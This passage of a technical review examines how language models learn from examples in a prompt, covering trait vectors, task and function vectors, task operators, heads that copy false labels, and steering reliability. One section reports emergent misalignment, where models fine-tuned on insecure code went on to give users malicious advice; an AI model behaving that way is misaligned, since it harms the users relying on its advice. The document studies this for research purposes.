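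However, the vectors come from activations while the model answers, so a direction that separates rude answers from polite ones may not separate the prompts that lead to them. The activation at the end of a prompt might also project strongly onto the vector because the prompt itself is rude. A fair test would compare prompts of the same kind that lead to different answers, and check whether the projection predicts those answers better than a reader or a simple text classifier could using only the prompt.

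Some trait vectors separate behaviours much better than others, even after the model has answered. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned to give advice, an impoliteness vector distinguished contemptuous answers from others with an AUROC of 0.98. The negative of a sycophancy vector did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.57) at distinguishing answers that centred on disagreeing with the user from those with no disagreement. The paper cautions that such results do not validate every trait vector. Vectors are named after the instructions used to produce them, and the sycophancy result suggests that the name can be a poor guide to what a vector detects.

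A projection might change because a fine-tuned model produces different text or because it represents the same text differently. To separate these causes, the researchers also measured the activations for a fixed answer while changing only the model or the information in the prompt. The same check would be useful for examples in a prompt. If the projection changes while the answer's text stays the same, the examples have affected how the model represents that answer, but this doesn't show that the change would affect what the model writes.

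### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In the most worrying cases, the training examples show one kind of bad behaviour and the model then shows others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models became misaligned more broadly, for example by giving users malicious advice. Giving the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching security, prevented this. The code alone therefore did not determine how the model would generalise, and Betley et al. left open how to predict such misalignment.

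*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigates why these models give misaligned answers to some questions and not others. A model's activations on the evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards.

This forecasts behaviour that the training examples did not show, but its scope is narrow. Activations from before fine-tuning contain no information about the fine-tuning data, so they can help identify which questions are vulnerable but cannot distinguish a harmful dataset from a harmless one. A description of each question's topic might allow a similar forecast, and the activations would need to predict better than that to show that looking inside the model was necessary.

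Zhang and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on the training and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. At the last token of the prompt, these shifts tended to be more similar when the two sets of prompts had more overlapping activations before fine-tuning. This measurement does involve the training data, so it could become the basis for predicting how far a dataset's effects will spread.

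Both studies changed the models' weights, so their results may not apply to examples in a prompt. A prompt influences a model only while the model is processing it, and that influence may depend on different components. Prediction from activations should be easier with prompts in one respect, because the activations at the query already include the effects of the examples. But behavioural testing is also easier, because anyone worried about a set of examples can follow it with unrelated questions and read the answers without training anything. Prediction from activations would be most useful where testing is weak, such as when the bad behaviour is rare or appears only in response to questions that nobody thought to ask.

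## Changing outputs by intervening on internal representations

Researchers may intervene on in-context learning to get the effect of examples without including them in every prompt, or to stop a model from following incorrect examples. For both purposes, the intervention has to produce the right output on new queries, which is harder than showing that a component has some effect on the output.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

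The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues and the function vectors of Todd and colleagues are the simplest substitutes for examples in a prompt. A researcher uses the same vector for every query in a task, and the model's later layers combine it with the query word.

This works when the same signal suits every query. It is less suitable for a task such as swapping the case of letters:

```
a -> A
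B -> b
c -> C
D ->
```

The expected continuation is *d*. The examples show two opposite conversions, and the query determines which one applies. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* argues that a task vector cannot represent both. According to the paper, an injected task vector acts like a single example that is a weighted sum of the original ones.

The argument uses attention without the softmax, which can perform a step of gradient descent. Such a layer multiplies the query by a matrix *W*, to which each demonstration with input *x* and output *y* contributes the matrix *yxᵀ*. Let (1, 0) stand for lowercase and (0, 1) for uppercase, ignoring which letter it is. One demonstration of each conversion gives

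```
lower -> upper    upper -> lower    both

    0  0              0  1          0  1
    1  0       +      0  0     =    1  0
```

The matrix on the right turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0), so it swaps the cases correctly. Now suppose the model averages the two demonstrations before using them. The averaged input is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the averaged output, which gives

```
0.25  0.25
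0.25  0.25
```

This matrix turns both lowercase and uppercase into (0.25, 0.25), which favors neither case. Other weights would not solve the problem, because a matrix made from one demonstration has rank one. All its outputs are therefore multiples of a single vector, but swapping cases needs outputs in two directions. The paper proves that a rank-one matrix can turn *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x* only if *y* equals *x* or −*x*.

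The table shows the results of testing this prediction in Llama-7B, with ten examples per prompt. In the mixed tasks, the examples and queries went in both directions.

| Task | Forwards, vector | Backwards, vector | Mixed, vector | Mixed, examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present tense to *-ing* form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
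| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

On the letter task, the vector could produce the right letter but not reliably the right case. It did better on copying (98 per cent) and antonyms (73 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for examples). The paper matches these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, *y* = *x* for copying and *y* = −*x* for antonyms. The match for antonyms also assumes that the model represents opposite words by roughly opposite vectors.

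The proof applies to simplified transformers, so it cannot establish why a vector fails in Llama. The letter task gives the best support for the proof's explanation, because the model scored perfectly there when given the examples. In the mixed version of the French task, the model scored only 54 per cent with the examples, so it evidently had trouble with the task even without compression.

If a single task vector is not enough because it acts like only one averaged demonstration, using several should help. To test this, the researchers replaced the activation at every arrow in the prompt with a different task vector. In Llama-13B, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2 per cent with no vectors, 70.4 per cent with one at the final arrow, and 72.5 per cent with one at every arrow. Each vector came from another ten-example prompt, so some of the improvement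 over using no vectors may come from those extra examples.

### Finding a negation and finding what it negates

Most tests of these vectors use single words. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) applied them to sentences from product reviews whose combinations of words did not appear in the demonstrations. The two tasks were to extract the negating expression (*not*, *no* or *n't*) and to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

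The tests of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B used only sentences that each model had answered correctly with ten examples. When a vector replaced the examples, accuracy on extracting the negation reached about 90 per cent in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B at the best layers. Accuracy on scope ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the required form of the answer.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that vectors may be poor at producing answers of several words, or that the models never clearly inferred the idea of scope from the examples. Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. Success on the easier task may not show much understanding of negation, because with ten examples the models extracted the negation correctly 62 and 64 per cent of the time, below the 65 per cent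 scored by a simple baseline.

Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, possibly because a task vector overwrites the residual stream, including anything unhelpful that earlier layers put there, while a function vector only adds to it.

### Splitting a head's output into two parts

A more flexible intervention would let the effect of the examples depend on what each attention head is already doing with the query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) derives such an intervention from the attention formula. This University of Virginia team is different from the one that studied mixtures of tasks.

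A head's output *u* is a weighted sum of value vectors. It splits into a part from the demonstrations and a part from everything else:

u = Σ aᵢvᵢ (other positions) + Σ aᵢvᵢ (demonstrations)

Let *Z* be the total by which the softmax divides, and *Z′* the share of that total that comes from positions outside the demonstrations. If the head ignored the demonstrations, the softmax would divide by *Z′* instead. Every remaining weight would then be larger by a factor of *Z*/*Z′*. Let *u′* be the head's output in that case. The first sum is therefore *u′* multiplied by *Z′*/*Z*, and

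u = wu′ + b

where *w* = *Z′*/*Z* is the attention left over for the rest of the prompt, and *b* is the second sum, which is what the head reads from the demonstrations.

Suppose a head attends to two query tokens and two demonstration tokens. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and each value vector has only one entry.)

| Position | exp(score) | Value | Weight without demonstrations | Weight with demonstrations |
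|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Query token 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Query token 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Demonstration token 1 | 4 | 10 | – | 0.5 |
| Demonstration token 2 | 2 | −2 | – | 0.25 |

Without the demonstrations, the output *u′* is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. The leftover attention *w* is 2/8 = 0.25, and *b* is 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 4.5. The formula gives 0.25 × 4 + 4.5 = 5.5, which equals the sum of all four weighted values.

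The identity holds exactly for each prompt because it only regroups a sum, so it is not evidence about how models learn from examples. It also doesn't reduce computation by itself, because finding *w* and *b* for a new query requires running the model on the demonstrations again.

Xiong and colleagues therefore average *w* and *b* over up to 32 prompts with different queries, and reuse the averages on new queries without the demonstrations. They call the full set of averages, over all heads and layers, a task operator. The reused values only approximate the effect of the demonstrations on a new query. Suppose a second query gives *u′* = 8, and the demonstrations would have produced *w* = 0.2 and *b* = 5, so the true output is 0.2 × 8 + 5 = 6.6. Reusing the first query's values gives a close result, 0.25 × 8 + 4.5 = 6.5. A fixed vector would instead add the first query's change, 5.5 − 4 =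 1.5, and give 9.5. Its error is larger because it does not reduce the attention paid to the query.

The approximation is good to the extent that *w* and *b* stay the same from query to query, and they mostly do. On average across four models and three tasks, the standard deviation of *w* was below a tenth of its mean at 81 per cent of the places measured, and the directions of *b* had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at 92 per cent. But these figures are a poor guide to whether the operator works. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, they barely changed when Xiong and colleagues averaged over 24 prompts instead of eight, but accuracy rose from 19.5 to 28.9 per cent. Accuracy may depend heavily on a few places where the averages are still poor.

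### Task operators on eight tasks

The table compares the operator with eight ordinary demonstrations in instruction-tuned models. The three percentages in each cell are the accuracy with neither, with the operator, and with the demonstrations.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English to French | 0 / 67 / 70 | 0 / 67 / 69 | 0 / 68 / 66 | 2 / 72 / 71 |
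| Singular to plural | 0 / 71 / 73 | 0 / 75 / 83 | 4 / 76 / 76 | 11 / 81 / 83 |
| Capitalise a list of letters | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Reverse a list | 0 / 39 / 44 | 0 / 60 / 67 | 0 / 31 / 22 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| Remove repeats from a list | 0 / 17 / 24 | 0 / 66 / 77 | 0 / 24 / 34 | 0 / 28 / 38 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75 / 86 / 89 | 59 / 79 / 91 | 58 / 68 / 70 | 38 / 76 / 80 |
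| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 24 / 51 / 56 | 19 / 51 / 61 | 25 / 25 / 27 | 28 / 25 / 29 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 18 / 33 / 38 | 21 / 33 / 35 | 26 / 23 / 24 | 24 / 24 / 26 |

The operator's advantage over fixed vectors was largest on reversing a list, where the right output at each step depends on the whole input. Task vectors scored at most 9 per cent and function vectors at most 21 per cent. But on removing repeats, function vectors came close to the operator in the Qwen models, scoring 16 and 57 per cent. In a repeat of that comparison with ten random choices of demonstrations, the operator averaged 27 and 64 per cent and function vectors 17 and 56 per cent.

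The operator did not help the Llama models on competition mathematics or graduate science, where the demonstrations themselves helped little or not at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the mathematics score from 27.6 to 25.4 per cent. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator reproduces the effect of the demonstrations, good or bad, rather than improving performance in general.

Higher scores on the reasoning tasks don't necessarily mean better reasoning. The scoring program looked for the words "The answer is" within 512 tokens, and the demonstrations all ended that way. Without demonstrations, the Qwen models scored 18 and 21 per cent on the four-option science questions, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because some answers were too long or in the wrong form. An operator made from the school arithmetic examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition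 mathematics to 51 per cent, as did one made from mathematics examples. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a reusable reasoning component, but a reusable way of ending an answer would have a similar effect.

When the researchers applied the operator in Qwen3-4B only to the fixed template words, such as *Input* and *Output*, accuracy on French translation stayed at 67 per cent, but accuracy on reversing lists fell from 39 to 8 per cent. Much of the operator's advantage on the harder tasks therefore comes from acting on the query and the generated text, where the fixed-vector methods they tested mostly do not act.

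They then removed either the scaling *w* or the addition *b* at the template words and re-estimated the other. Both reduced versions scored zero on the five word and list tasks. These results do not rule out additive vectors, since function vectors, which are also additive, reached 37 to 64 per cent on French translation in the other three models. The version with only *b* may have failed because adding a change to every layer at once, without scaling, pushes the network into unusual states. On school arithmetic, this version scored 35 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the model with no intervention.

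The results come from one preprint and depend on the prompt's format, even though Xiong and colleagues made and tested each operator in the same format. When they replaced the words *Input* and *Output* with an arrow, Qwen3-8B's score on removing repeats fell from 66 to 8 per cent with the operator, and from 77 to 35 per cent with demonstrations.

### Late-layer heads and false labels

The same tools can weaken the influence of examples. In an early attempt, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models demonstrations with consistently false labels. For example, every positive review in a prompt might be labeled *negative*. They tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on fourteen classification datasets.

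Converting the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers, showed where the false labels took effect. In the early layers, demonstrations with true and false labels led to similar accuracy. At a certain depth, accuracy began to fall with false labels while it kept rising with true ones. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets.

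Removing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised its accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent when the examples in the prompt had false labels, and lowered it only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent when they had true labels. Removing only the attention heads in those layers did almost as well, while removing the MLPs changed little. The result did not fully hold in the larger GPT-NeoX, where removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with false labels.

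Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They scored each head by how much more it attended to labels whose inputs belonged to the query's class than to other labels. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with about zero for random heads. They chose these heads using an artificial dataset, then ablated them on the other fourteen datasets. On average, this closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false labels, whereas ablating five random heads barely narrowed it. Ablating the chosen heads reduced accuracy with true labels only slightly.

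The benefit varied by dataset. When half the labels in the prompt were false, ablating the five heads closed 66 per cent of the gap on a dataset of poems but widened it by 20 per cent on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. Halawi and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of the components responsible, and that replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros might do less damage.

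A more basic limitation is that these heads copy labels whether they are true or false. The score picks out heads that look up labels by class, as the reader heads in Gao and Gao's circuit do. Ablating them does little harm when the labels are ordinary words like *positive*, because the model can classify the text without the examples. With arbitrary labels, as in the parcel prompt, the same ablation would probably leave the model unable to answer. Consistent with this, when Halawi and colleagues replaced *positive* and *negative* with *A* and *B*, stopping at an earlier layer no longer gave better than random accuracy.

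### Misleading rules in Qwen3-4B

*When Context Misleads* describes a newer experiment that intervenes on late-layer MLP neurons. These neurons become more active with misleading demonstrations and favour the answer those demonstrations imply. In each prompt, someone presents a false theory, supports it with worked examples, and then asks about the real world. One such theory is that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. For a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, this rule gives a force of 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

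Large models have this weakness too. Among responses that gave either the true answer or the false rule's answer, the share that gave the true one ranged from 14 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol across six large recent models.

The neuron experiment used only Qwen3-4B Base. For each theory, the researchers compared the full prompt with one that had the theory and the question but no worked examples. They used 486 theories to select neurons and kept 209 others for the test. They searched only the last twelve layers and considered only neurons whose activity changed in the same direction in at least 60 per cent of cases.

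On the 209 test theories, they ran the full prompt but replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from the prompt without the examples. The table shows how much this changed the difference between the true answer's logit and the false answer's, measured at the first token where the two answers differ. The controls were five random sets of neurons from the same layers, with roughly matched responses to the examples.

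| Neurons replaced | Change in the true answer's favour | Range for random sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| Top 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| Top 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The changes are in the predicted direction and larger than those from the random sets, but they are tiny. A shift of 0.069 multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.07, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to just under 52 per cent. The standard error of 0.035 is about the size of the effects, so there is only weak evidence that the average effect is above zero.

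The highest-ranked neuron's direct contribution was more than twenty times that of the second, but its activity changed in the usual direction in only 60.5 per cent of the cases used for selection. Its average may therefore depend heavily on a minority of prompts.

The researchers say the result is consistent with a late pathway partly concentrated in a few neurons. They do not claim that these neurons uniquely represent in-context learning. They acknowledge that removing the examples also changes the prompt's length and format, so some neurons may respond to those changes instead of the false rule. Replacing these neurons does very little to control the model.

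### Uneven effects across inputs

Most of the results so far are averages, which can hide inputs on which an intervention backfires. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured how far steering vectors moved a model towards a behaviour on individual questions. The effect varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. On some datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. Many behaviours barely changed under steering.

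Part of the variation came from the form of the answers. Models tended to respond differently when the option that showed the behaviour was *A* rather than *B*, or *Yes* rather than *No*, even though the researchers had balanced these options when making the vectors. A trait's vector may therefore partly encode the answer letter.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the same experiments before investigating the causes of their results. It notes that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 14B Chat, so success depends more on the dataset than on the model. The vectors worked best on prompts where the model already showed the behaviour, where steering is least needed. They had smaller effects when the prompt contained added instructions for or against the behaviour.

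These vectors came from contrasting answers to questions about behaviour, not from demonstrations of a task, so their failure rates may not apply to function vectors or task operators. The same check would still be useful for both, because a gain in average accuracy does not show how many correct answers the intervention made wrong.

### Choosing where and how strongly to intervene

A poor choice of settings, such as layer or strength, can also remove an intervention's benefit. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that function vectors worked best in the middle layers and task vectors in later ones. To test the fixed-vector methods fairly, Xiong and colleagues tried most of them at every layer and used the layer that performed best on separate validation prompts. For another method, which adds a vector at all layers, they tried eight strengths, but accuracy on French translation stayed below 1 per cent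 in every model.

Choosing settings on the test prompts would exaggerate the benefit. When Xiong and colleagues kept only the most important fifth of an operator's locations in Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on removing repeats rose from 66 to 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent with real demonstrations. When they used validation prompts to decide how many locations to keep, accuracy reached 75 per cent.

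Stronger steering is not always better either, as Bigelow and colleagues found with personas.

### Comparison with changing the prompt or the weights

The alternative to a task operator is to leave the examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight arithmetic examples made the average prompt 1,602 tokens long, compared with 69 without them. Processing the examples afresh for every question took about nine times as much computation as using the operator, so after about 36 questions the operator had saved as much computation as it took to make. But a system can also store the examples' keys and values and reuse them. The difference in computation then shrank to about 5 per cent, and the operator mainly saved memory, using 25 megabytes per question instead of 216. Storing the examples also avoids the operator's approximation, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score on this task by 12 percentage points.

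The obvious alternative to changing neurons' activations is to delete the misleading examples. In *When Context Misleads*, deleting them raised the share of true answers by an average of 30 percentage points across the Qwen3 base models. Removing only the statement of the false theory raised it by 8 points, and removing both raised it by 44. The neuron experiment measured logits rather than answers, so the results are not directly comparable, but a shift of 0.069 logits could hardly produce a change of that size. Deleting examples requires knowing that they are misleading, but so did replacing the neurons' activations, because the replacements came from a prompt without the examples.

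Fine-tuning had mixed results. The researchers trained models on pairs of prompts in which the demonstrated rule either did or did not apply to the question. The share of true answers rose from 21 to 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24 to 37 per cent in Qwen3-14B, and scores on ordinary in-context learning also improved. In Qwen3-4B, the share of true answers stayed at about 27 per cent. An older method, which trains models to learn arbitrary labels from examples, made Qwen3-8B much more likely to follow false rules, and its share of true answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

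## What happens to the explanations when prompts vary

Small changes in format can lower a model's score even when the prompt still contains demonstrations, as Xiong and colleagues found when they replaced template words with an arrow. The score does not show what changed inside the model. The same attention heads may have represented the task differently, or other heads may have represented it instead. The model may also have found the right answer but written it in a format the scoring program rejected. Nor does a score show when two prompts lead to the same answer through different internal computations.

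### How much outputs depend on the form of the prompt

In 2021, Lu et al. showed that reordering the same examples could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often did not suit another. In 2023, Sclar et al. varied formatting choices such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy with examples in the prompt differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that this sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning.

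More recent measurements show that the problem remains. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Some of this sensitivity is to the form of the answer rather than the task. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examines 140,000 answers from four instruction-tuned models to single questions in five formats. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the text. The margin avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of two given labels, regardless of what the model would have written.

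### One relation in three formats

Function vectors seemed fairly independent of format, since the vectors that Todd and colleagues took from lists of word pairs also worked in ordinary sentences. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this more directly in Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The test covered seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in 50 open-ended English prompts, 50 open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and 50 multiple-choice English prompts, for a total of 1,050.

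An open-ended antonym prompt and a multiple-choice one might look like this:

```
early -> late
full -> empty
happy ->
```

```
early -> ?
(a) green  (b) late  (c) tall  (d) round
Answer: (b)

happy -> ?
(a) flat  (b) wide  (c) sad  (d) cold
Answer: (
```

Both prompts ask for the opposite of *happy*, but in Llama 3.1 70B the cosine similarity between their function vectors was close to zero, so the vectors do not represent only that relation. Vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, which means the format affected them more than the relation did. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required the word itself, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the grouping.

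The prompt format changed the representation of a relation more than it changed which heads had the largest causal effects. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten by causal effect in all three formats. Their outputs distinguished between relations within multiple-choice prompts, but for the same relation, their outputs were nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. Another six heads ranked in the top ten only for multiple-choice prompts.

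### Looking for heads that represent the relation alone

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation regardless of the prompt's format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They measured the rank correlation between these similarities and a list that has 1 for each pair with the same relation and 0 for every other pair. The following example uses four prompts and invented similarities.

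| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Antonym, open-ended / antonym, multiple-choice | Yes | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Plural, open-ended / plural, multiple-choice | Yes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Antonym, open-ended / plural, open-ended | No | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, multiple-choice | No | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym, open-ended / plural, multiple-choice | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
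| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, open-ended | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Head A's two highest similarities are for the two pairs of prompts that share a relation, and its rank correlation is 0.83. Head B groups the prompts by format, and its rank correlation is zero. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations. Selecting heads this way doesn't take into account whether they affect the answer.

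These heads were mostly not the ones that make up function vectors. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The rankings still overlap more than they would by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten, compared with the 28 in the table. Concept vectors also retain some information about the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.55.

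### Steering away from a French translation

Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. For the query *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 per cent probability to *sa*, the start of the French word *salé*, and 2 per cent to the antonym *sweet*. They then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

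| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open-ended French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | Opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

The function vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms such as *sucré* and *doux*, and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vectors favoured *sweet* in every case.

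This example shows the vectors under good conditions, because the researchers had chosen the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts, and the table uses the layer where each vector worked best when the formats matched. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Another test used Spanish prompts mixing Spanish antonyms with translations into English. Concept vectors from English prompts moved the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* for *vivo*. This suggests that they encode the relation, while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

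Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt rather than introduce one. Activation patching did not identify the concept-vector heads as causes of the answer, even when the researchers moved activations between formats. It identified some of the usual function-vector heads instead. Patching the best head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the correct answer's probability by 0.23 on average, compared with only 0.02 in the opposite direction. Two vectors can therefore point in almost unrelated directions and still make the same answer more likely, presumably because later layers can use either one.

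Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then carry out, or may be a backup. Ablating the concept heads alone and together with the function-vector heads could help distinguish these possibilities. The search required a head to represent all seven relations, so it could have missed heads that represent just one relation across all formats.

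### Heads that oppose the latest label

Gao and Gao reordered the twelve examples in their labelling prompts, keeping each example's content and format the same. Qwen3-4B's average margin did not change, but the margin moved by more than 1 nat on half of the individual prompts. The average margin was only 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size can easily change the answer.

The reader heads are one source of this sensitivity. Their attention scores are higher for later labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last. Other things being equal, a reader head would put 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention on the last label as on the first.

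Another set of 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, counteracts this bias by lowering the score of the most recent label. Gao and Gao call these heads *brakes*. Ablating them on new prompts raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. Without the brakes, the model was more confident in the right answer on average, but it also became biased toward whichever label appeared last.

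Both can be true, as these invented figures show. Suppose the correct answer is *bar* and the same examples appear in two orders, the first ending with a *foo* example and the second with a *bar* example. The intact model has margins of 0.6 and 0.8 nats on the two prompts. Removing the brakes changes them to −0.5 and 4.7. The average margin rises from 0.7 to 2.1, but the model now gets the first prompt wrong.

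A bias towards the last label cannot account for the whole rise. If that label is right as often as it is wrong, the bias raises the margin in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so the effects cancel out on average. The brakes must therefore also oppose the correct label more generally. This fits Gao and Gao's description of them as heads that push against a label the model is copying, since that label is usually correct.

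The other two models have similar heads, arranged differently. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads account for most of the order effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head that Gao and Gao ablated changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but ablating the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

Gao and Gao fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on prompts with many examples and another on prompts with few. They expected the first copy to develop stronger brakes, because a preference for recent labels reduces accuracy more when there are many examples. But ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, close to the original 1.39. It is still unclear how training produces these heads, or whether they explain the large order effects that Lu et al. found in other models and tasks.

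### Labels that have meanings of their own

Prompt writers usually choose meaningful labels, such as *animal* and *food*, instead of arbitrary ones, such as *foo* and *bar*. A model can then get the answer from the examples, the meanings of the labels, or both.

Gao and Gao separated these influences by writing each prompt twice. In one version, sentences about animals had the label *animal* and sentences about food had the label *food*. The other version exchanged the two labels throughout. In both, the correct answer was the one that followed the examples. Let *R* be the part of the margin that follows the examples and *P* the part that follows the words' meanings. Meaning supports the correct answer in the ordinary version and opposes it in the exchanged version, so

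ordinary margin = R + P

exchanged margin = R − P

In Qwen3-4B, the ordinary margin was 5.40 nats and the exchanged margin was 0.35. *R* is half their sum, about 2.87, and *P* is half their difference, about 2.52. The table shows these quantities, in nats, for four sizes of Qwen3. The last row is the sum of the increases in *P* from ablating, one at a time, the heads that reduce it.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
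|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| *R*, following the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| *P*, following word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Summed effect of heads restraining *P* | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Any two numbers have half a sum and half a difference, so the calculation does not show that the model has a separate mechanism for each part. Gao and Gao argue from interventions that the meaning part lies mostly outside their circuit. For example, removing the MLPs other than the circuit's late ones lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary word labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. But the margin is about three times as large with word labels, so the removal reduced it by a similar proportion in both cases, which makes the comparison weak evidence for a separate route.

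Gao and Gao got clearer evidence by keeping only the heads they had identified with arbitrary labels. With word labels, those heads preserved about a quarter of *R* in Qwen3-4B and a little under half in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B, most of the rest came from the 110 upper-layer heads that Gao and Gao later added to the circuit. Many of these heads already attended to the matching labels when the labels were symbols, but ablating them in that case had little effect. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many heads can raise the logit of a word like *animal*, while only a few can copy an arbitrary token. With the extra heads included, *R* was within 0.16 nats of its normal value, although this result depends on what replaces the outputs of the removed heads.

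The lookup therefore extends to meaningful labels, but the list of responsible heads does not. Gao and Gao predicted they would find at most ten more heads in the last eight layers, but they found 37.

### Why larger models follow flipped labels

Wei et al. found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges as models get larger. Even the smallest Qwen3 model has readers, brakes and a repeat signal, but Gao and Gao found that the balance between *R* and *P* changes with size. When the labels are exchanged, *R* and *P* almost cancel in the smallest model, while in the largest *P* is only 73 per cent of *R*, so the model follows the examples.

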